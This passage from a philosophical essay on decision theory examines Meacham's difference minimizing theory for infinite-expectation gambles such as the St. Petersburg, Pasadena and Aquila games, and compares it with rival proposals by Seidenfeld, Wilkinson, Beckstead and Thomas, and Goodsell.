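Meacham also questions whether fair bets are always harmless. Under Replacement Parity, an act stays exactly as good if you replace an outcome worth u with equal chances of 0 and 2u, any number of times. If you start with a sure payoff of 1, you can replace it with equal chances of 0 and 2, then replace the 2 with equal chances of 0 and 4, and so on. After k steps you have a 1/2^k chance of 2^k and otherwise get 0, so the expected utility is still 1. But after infinitely many steps you get 0 with probability 1, which is worse than a sure 1, so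 everyone has to restrict the principle. Meacham restricts it to finitely many replacements, so it doesn't cover the move from St. Petersburg to Double or Nothing, which takes infinitely many, one for each prize.

This restriction is stricter than it needs to be. The sure 1 disappeared because the same money was bet again and again, whereas Double or Nothing stakes each prize only once. If a game has a finite expected utility, staking every prize once leaves that expected utility unchanged, even if there are infinitely many prizes. A critic could therefore accept Replacement Parity for only a single round of bets. This would block the argument from 1 to 0 but still make Double or Nothing as good as St. Petersburg.

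A better answer to the critic is to consider more rounds. If one round leaves the game exactly as good, then so should a second, and so on up to a twentieth. After twenty rounds, you have about a one in a million chance of holding anything, and if you do, you hold at least 1,048,576. Plain St. Petersburg gives you the same chance of every payoff that large, and all the smaller prizes too. The twenty "fair" bets only remove the prizes below 1,048,576. Under difference minimizing theory, the loss is 10, or 1/2 per round. This comparison makes the verdict against a single round much less strange.

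Meacham treats the puzzle about averages similarly. Average Betweenness is the principle that if a is better than c by x, and b is better than c by y, then the average of a and b is better than c by some amount from x to y. When c is St. Petersburg, the two bets score −1/2 each, but their average scores 0. Meacham concludes that the principle holds only when there are finitely many states. This restriction is again stronger than necessary, because the principle also holds with infinitely many states if all the gambles have finite expected utilities.

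### The St. Petersburg Panoply

Seidenfeld and colleagues also proved that Stochastic Equivalence is inconsistent with a few assumptions about rational preference, and this result is harder to answer. Meacham presents a simplified version, the St. Petersburg Panoply, with seven options. Their payoffs depend on n, the number of the toss that ends the St. Petersburg game, and on one more fair coin toss.

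| Option | Further toss is heads | Further toss is tails | Payoffs if n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| sp (St. Petersburg) | 2^(n−1) | 2^(n−1) | 4 or 4 |
| do (Double or One) | 2^n | 1 | 8 or 1 |
| od (One or Double) | 1 | 2^n | 1 or 8 |
| [do − sp] | 2^(n−1) | 1 − 2^(n−1) | 4 or −3 |
| [sp − od] | 2^(n−1) − 1 | −2^(n−1) | 3 or −4 |
| [do − sp] − [sp − od] | 1 | 1 | 1 or 1 |
| 0 (Nothing) | 0 | 0 | 0 or 0 |

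The brackets stand for subtraction in each state, so [do − sp] pays whatever Double or One pays minus whatever St. Petersburg pays. Double or One is Double or Nothing with a consolation prize of 1, which restores the probabilities of the St. Petersburg game. So sp, do and od all have the same chances of the same payoffs. Yet do and od together pay 2^n + 1 in every state, while two St. Petersburg prizes come to only 2^n. The argument turns this extra unit into a contradiction, using four premises:

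- *Negative transitivity.* If a rational agent has no preference between a and b, and none between b and c, then the agent has none between a and c. (Preferences must also be transitive, and nobody prefers an option to itself.)
- *Coherent Indifference.* If the agent has no preference between a and b, then the agent has none between [a − b], [b − a] and 0.
- *Coherent Strict Preference.* If a pays more than b in every state, by at least some fixed positive amount, then the agent prefers a.
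- *Stochastic Equivalence for preferences.* The agent has no preference between gambles with the same probabilities of the same utilities.

By Stochastic Equivalence, the agent has no preference among sp, do and od. Coherent Indifference then rules out a preference between [do − sp] and 0, and between [sp − od] and 0. By negative transitivity, the agent has no preference between [do − sp] and [sp − od]. By Coherent Indifference again, the agent has no preference between the difference of these two gambles and 0. But that difference is a sure payoff of 1, which Coherent Strict Preference ranks above 0.

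### Equal value and the absence of a preference

Seidenfeld and colleagues respond by giving up Stochastic Equivalence. Meacham instead gives up negative transitivity, on the grounds that two gambles can be unranked without being equally good. Winning or losing 2 on a fair coin is exactly as good as doing nothing, and adding 0.01 to either option would make it the better one. By contrast, [do − sp] combines larger and larger gains and losses at smaller and smaller probabilities, and the theory gives no value for the difference between it and 0. Adding 1 to either option wouldn't change this.

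When a lack of preference can mean this, it need not be transitive. Let dn be Double or Nothing. The theory doesn't rank [do − sp] or [dn − sp] against 0. But it ranks [do − sp] above [dn − sp] by 1/2, because [do − sp] pays 1 more if the further toss is tails and the same if it is heads. Similarly, someone may have no preference between a career in law and one in music, and still have none if the law firm raises its offer by 100 a year, yet clearly prefer the higher offer to the lower one.

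This is a good reason to reject negative transitivity, but it doesn't answer every version of the argument. If we read "no preference" as "equally good" throughout, the step from one gamble to the other by way of 0 is valid, because equality is transitive. Meacham then has to reject Coherent Indifference, since his theory counts do and sp as equally good but doesn't count [do − sp] as equal to 0. He can reasonably do so. Under that premise, two gambles are equally good only if their state-by-state differences are worth nothing overall, and difference minimizing theory replaces state-by-state comparison with matching by rank.

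The theorem doesn't favour the rival theory of Vallentyne and Lauwers either. They don't rank sp, do and od against one another, and they don't rank [do − sp] or [sp − od] against 0. But they rank [do − sp] above [sp − od] by 1, so they also have to give up negative transitivity.

### Swapping your way to a loss

Without negative transitivity, an agent can lose value for certain through a series of permissible choices. Suppose you own [do − sp] and someone offers you 0 in exchange. The theory doesn't rank these, so it permits you to accept. Later, the same person offers you [sp − od] in exchange for 0, and the theory permits this too. But [sp − od] pays exactly 1 less than [do − sp] in every state, so two permissible swaps have left you 1 unit worse off.

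The loss can be any size. If we subtract a million from every payoff of [do − sp], the theory still doesn't rank the result against 0, so you could lose a million in two swaps. Vallentyne and Lauwers's theory has the same weakness, because it permits taking Double or Nothing at any fee.

An extra rule, that a symmetric gamble is worth its midpoint, would take care of this particular case. The payoffs of [do − sp] are symmetric around 1/2, so a payoff any given distance above 1/2 is as likely as one the same distance below it. Under the rule, [do − sp] is worth 1/2 and [sp − od] is worth −1/2, and neither swap is permissible. But other gaps would remain. For example, the theory doesn't rank 0 against a version of Varying Pasadena whose running totals move between −2 and 2 forever, and it still doesn't if we subtract 1 from every payoff. So you could swap the game for 0, and then 0 for the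 same game minus 1.

Philosophers who allow gaps in rational preferences usually reply that you should take account of options you have already given up. You should therefore refuse the second offer, because you once had [do − sp], which is better than [sp − od]. You may still swap [do − sp] for 0, but you won't end up with something worse than you started with.

Meacham probably cannot use this defence. Suppose two people must each choose between 0 and [sp − od], and one of them gave up [do − sp] to get there while the other didn't. The defence forbids the first to take [sp − od] but permits the second to, although both face the same probabilities and utilities. Meacham's main argument for Stochastic Equivalence was that only probabilities and utilities could matter to prudence, and Meacham's examples of things that don't matter included past plans and the shape of the decision tree.

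The stochastic principles themselves are compatible with the defence. They compare acts available in the same choice, and a rule about past options can treat any two such acts alike if they have the same probabilities of the same utilities. Meacham could therefore adopt the rule and keep both principles, but would need a narrower argument for them that shows the payout mechanism is irrelevant without implying that the agent's history is too.

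Otherwise, Meacham has to accept that permissible choices can add up to a certain loss. This is less of a problem if you know about both offers in advance and can commit to a plan, because the theory forbids the plan of swapping twice, which is worse by 1 than keeping [do − sp]. But a plan helps only if you stick to it, and a theory that ignores past plans gives you no reason to stick to it once you hold 0.

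## What does the theory imply when value has no upper limit?

Difference minimizing theory agrees with the rule of maximizing expected utility wherever expected utilities are finite. Suppose you can have 100 units of utility for certain, or a one-in-a-million chance of a prize and otherwise nothing. The gamble is better if the prize is worth more than 100 million units, because its expected utility is then above 100. In general, a chance p of a prize is better than a sure amount M if the prize is worth more than M/p. If utility has no upper limit, some possible prize is that large however small p is.

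### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, argue that the alternatives are also hard to accept. In their example, you hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by 10 and lowers its probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, the chance that your ticket works is less than 1 in 10^21, so you will almost certainly die that night.

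A theory can respond in three ways:

- *Reckless.* For any sure payoff and any positive probability, however small, some finite prize with that probability is better.
- *Timid.* Sometimes no increase in a prize, however large, makes up for a slight drop in its probability.
- *Non-transitive.* A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

If a larger prize can always make up for a slight drop in probability, a chain of improvements leads from a sure payoff to a prize with a probability as small as you like. By transitivity, that last gamble is better than the sure payoff. A theory must therefore deny that a larger prize can always make up for the drop, reject transitivity, or accept this conclusion.

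Meacham's theory is reckless if utility has no upper limit. The same is true of every theory that agrees with expected utility on simple gambles, so the recklessness does not come from matching outcomes by rank.

Allowing for error in estimates of tiny probabilities changes which prizes are large enough to justify a gamble, but some still are. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) describes a stranger who promises Pascal a vast number of happy days in exchange for a wallet worth one such day. Pascal puts the chance that the stranger is honest at either 10^-16 or 10^-20, but this is guesswork, and the sensible figure is the average, about 5 × 10^-17. The stranger always offers enough days to make the deal look worth 1.5 days. If Pascal guessed 10^-16, the offer is really worth 0.75 days, and Pascal should refuse. If Pascal guessed 10^-20, the offer is 10,000 times larger and is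 really worth about 7,500 days. Pascal should therefore plan to accept only when the stranger seems less honest.

The St. Petersburg game is more extreme, because the theory ranks it above every sure finite amount. Whatever you win, you would rather have a fresh game, even though a fresh game is no better than the one you just played. Beckstead and Thomas show that other reckless theories face this problem too. Under such a theory, there is a prize so large that a 1/2 chance of it is better than some sure payoff, a second prize so large that a 1/4 chance of it is better than the first for sure, and so on. A game that offers all these prizes with these probabilities is better than each of its outcomes, provided that the theory is transitive and never ranks a gamble lower for paying more.

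### Is the future a gamble of this kind?

Wilkinson argues that such gambles matter in practice if we judge acts by their effect on the total moral value of the future. In Wilkinson's model, life spreads into clusters that the expansion of the universe pulls too far apart to affect one another. Each cluster may die out or found a new one. The size of the total value depends on the clusters' combined lifespan in years, and the value is equally likely to be positive or negative.

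Wilkinson models this future with the Aquila game, which yields value v with probability density a/(b + |v|^1.5), for positive constants a and b. The chance of a value above v shrinks only about as fast as 1/√v, so expected gains and expected losses are both infinite. In a skewed Aquila game, good and bad futures are not equally likely.

The formula Wilkinson quotes has tails like Aquila's only if clusters reproduce exactly as fast as they die, so Wilkinson's claim that the future has no expected value whenever they reproduce at least as fast needs correcting. If clusters die faster, the expected total is finite. If they reproduce faster, there is a positive chance that they never die out, in which case the total is infinite, and Wilkinson sets infinite values aside.

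Uncertainty about the rates restores the conclusion. If the death rate exceeds the birth rate by d, a single cluster and its descendants last an average of 1/d years in total. If d can be arbitrarily close to 0, and values near 0 are not especially unlikely, the average of 1/d is infinite. The tails are then thinner than Aquila's, but there is still no expected value. Wilkinson adds that even a small probability of such a model leaves every option without an expected value.

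Wilkinson proposes five choices that a good theory should be able to handle:

| Choice | What the act changes | Basic version | Full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Change | Nothing, as when choosing a breakfast cereal | equal | equal |
| Improving the Present | Adds a fixed amount s to every outcome | better by s | better by s |
| Improving the Future | Makes a good future likelier and a bad one less likely | infinitely better | infinitely better |
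| Reducing Extinction Risk | Raises the chance that there is a long future at all | no verdict | equal if good and bad futures are equally likely, infinitely better if good ones are likelier |
| Multifarious Changes | Combines several of these effects | usually no verdict | a verdict |

Expected utility and weak expectations do not rank any of these pairs. The basic version of Meacham's theory usually gives no verdict when an act changes the chance of survival, because survival makes both enormous gains and enormous losses more likely, and both areas are infinite. It still gives a verdict if the act makes good futures more likely and bad ones less likely overall.

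According to Wilkinson, Easwaran's principal values also rank all five pairs. This seems to overstate what they can do, because every positively skewed Aquila game has an infinite principal value. Ranking two of these games requires comparing them directly, as Meacham does.

These verdicts have a drawback. Suppose you can either save a million lives for certain or raise humanity's chance of survival by one in a trillion. If good futures are even slightly likelier than bad ones, the full version ranks the second option as infinitely better. An ordinary prize must be larger to make up for a lower probability, but here any increase in probability is enough, however small. If bad futures are slightly likelier, the same increase is infinitely bad. So an infinite difference in value can depend on whether the chance of a good future is 50.1% or 49.9%. Wilkinson suspects that every faithful extension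 of expected value theory must rank such small changes in probability above every finite gain.

### Does mixing preserve the ranking?

Independence is the principle that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. For example, if A is better than B, then a coin toss between A and C should be better than a coin toss between B and C.

The basic version satisfies it. Let G_A(v) be the chance that A pays more than v. We can again add up the area between two quantile functions level by level:

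∫₀¹ (Q_A(x) − Q_B(x)) dx = ∫ (G_A(v) − G_B(v)) dv, over all levels v

If we mix each gamble with C, keeping A or B with probability p, the chance of exceeding v becomes pG_A(v) + (1 − p)G_C(v) for the mixture with A and pG_B(v) + (1 − p)G_C(v) for the mixture with B. The C terms cancel when we subtract one from the other, so the area is p times what it was. It therefore stays positive if it was positive and undefined if it was undefined.

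Wilkinson points out that the full version violates Independence. For example, suppose a future with Aquila payoffs has a 45% chance of being good, a 5% chance of being bad and a 50% chance of containing nothing. The full version counts an even Aquila game as exactly as good as nothing. By Independence, replacing the nothing with the even game should not make the future better or worse. The replacement raises the chance of a good future to 70% and of a bad one to 30%.

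But the sorted payoffs near the top of the line are proportional to the square of the chance of a good future, and those near the bottom to the square of the chance of a bad one. The new gamble's lead at the top is therefore proportional to 0.70² − 0.45² = 0.2875, and its shortfall at the bottom to 0.30² − 0.05² = 0.0875. As the cutoff rises, the difference between the lead and the shortfall grows without limit, so the full version ranks the new gamble as infinitely better.

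In *Flummoxing expectations*, Wilkinson (2024) proves that any theory that satisfies Independence in full generality must violate at least one of several other conditions that together seem just as plausible. This makes violating Independence easier to excuse, although it doesn't show that Independence is the condition to give up.

*Symmetries of Value* (Goodsell 2025) keeps value unbounded and adds two assumptions to a theory that already includes Independence and Stochastic Dominance. The first is that adding a constant to all payoffs, or multiplying them by a positive number, should leave the ranking of gambles unchanged. The second is that reversing the sign of all payoffs should reverse the ranking. Goodsell proves that these principles are consistent. With a further continuity assumption, they support Colyvan's relative expectations and give the Pasadena game a value of ln 2.

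They also settle some games that the full version cannot. Suppose a game pays −2, 4, −8, 16 and so on, depending on the toss that ends it. Half the time you get −2, and otherwise you get −2 times the payoff of a fresh game. If the game is worth x, then x = −1 − x, so x is −1/2.

Goodsell's theory ranks every pair of gambles, and Goodsell notes that mathematicians who accept only explicit constructions would reject such a ranking. But the consistency proof shows that accepting Stochastic Dominance, which Meacham most wants to keep, doesn't require giving up Independence.

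### Where should the cutoff go?

Wilkinson's proposal, Invariant Value Theory, cuts off gambles by probability instead of by the size of the payoff. It orders the outcomes by value, leaves out a small probability ε at each end, takes the expected value of the rest, and lets ε shrink to 0. The extended form does this to the differences between two gambles' quantile functions. It ranks all five of Wilkinson's pairs without needing a stable-tails condition, but it also violates Independence.

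It has one clear advantage over Meacham's full version, which can rank gambles in a circle. Pick a whole number k with probability proportional to 1/k², then roll a fair three-sided die. Three gambles pay the same base prize, (3k + roll)², plus a bonus:

| Gamble | Roll of 1 | Roll of 2 | Roll of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2k | k | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2k | k |
| C | k | 0 | 2k |

The base prize rises so fast that the outcomes fall in the same order in all three gambles, so matching by rank compares them roll by roll. A pays 2k more than B on a roll of 1, and k less on a roll of 2 or 3, so the differences average 0 for each k. But a cutoff of n includes the losses of k up to k = n, and the gains of 2k only up to k = n/2. The total approaches −0.28, and the tails are stable, so A is worse than B by 0.28. By the same calculation, B is worse than C and C is worse than A. If all three are available,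 none is permissible under the full version.

The full version is therefore non-transitive as well as reckless. Invariant Value Theory avoids this because it removes the same parts of the line in every comparison, so the values add up. It ranks the three gambles as equal.

Critics can still ask why the cutoff should move towards both ends at the same speed. Wilkinson considers starting a third of the way along the line and moving twice as fast towards the top as towards the bottom. The reply is that only equal speeds give every symmetric gamble the value of its midpoint.

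This rules out lopsided cutoffs but doesn't settle what to cut. We could instead count every payoff above n as n and every payoff below −n as −n, compare the expected utilities of the capped gambles, and let n grow. This rule also values symmetric gambles at their midpoints and cannot rank gambles in a circle. It agrees with the basic version wherever the basic version ranks two gambles, and it values Pasadena at ln 2. It also satisfies Independence, so by Wilkinson's theorem it must break some other condition.

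The charge of arbitrariness remains serious because the choice of cutoff can reverse a ranking. Suppose one future has a 45% chance of being good and a 5% chance of being bad, while another has a 65% chance of being good and a 35% chance of being bad. Under the capped rule, the first is infinitely better, because its chance of being good exceeds its chance of being bad by 40 percentage points, compared with 30 for the second. Under Invariant Value Theory and Meacham's full version, the second is infinitely better.

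### Would bounded utility or risk sensitivity be better?

If utility has an upper and a lower limit, every gamble has a finite expected utility, and there is no need for difference minimizing theory. But bounded utility leads to timidity. In an example from Beckstead and Thomas, 10^10 years of happy life bring you very close to the upper limit. One option gives you 10^10 happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The other gives you 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. Bounded utility can favour the first option, which gives up a 1/2 chance of about 10^80 more happy years to avoid a 1/2 chance of one more second of misery.

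If the limit applies to the value of the whole world, the importance of helping people here can also depend on how well things went in distant galaxies. This is a strong objection to a limit on moral value, but a weaker one to a limit on how good things can be for one person. Bounded utility is therefore a more serious rival to Meacham's theory, which is about prudence, than to Wilkinson's.

Risk sensitivity keeps value unlimited but makes utility grow more slowly than value. Wilkinson suggests using the square root of an outcome's size, with a minus sign for bad outcomes. The square roots of Aquila's payoffs still have no expected value, though their cube roots do. But cube roots have no upper limit, so the chooser remains reckless, and a game with fatter tails brings the original problem back. Cube roots also make the chooser prefer a 1/2 chance of losing 2 million to a sure loss of 1 million.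 Wilkinson's own objection is that such a theory imposes an attitude to risk that the agent may not share.

### A symmetric game against nothing

Meacham shows that even the full version of the theory cannot rank a 50/50 mixture of St. Petersburg and its negative against a sure 0. This mixture is the symmetric game from Vallentyne and Lauwers that loses its principal value if we add 1 to every payoff. Its tails are unstable, so the theory assigns no value and permits both options.

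Invariant Value Theory and Goodsell's theory both assign the mixture a value of 0. If the mixture were better than 0, reversing every payoff would make it worse than 0, but the reversal gives the same gamble back.

All three theories therefore permit either option, but they disagree if we add 1,000 to each of the mixture's payoffs. Invariant Value Theory and Goodsell's theory then count the mixture as 1,000 better than getting nothing, while Meacham's full version still permits you to choose to get nothing.
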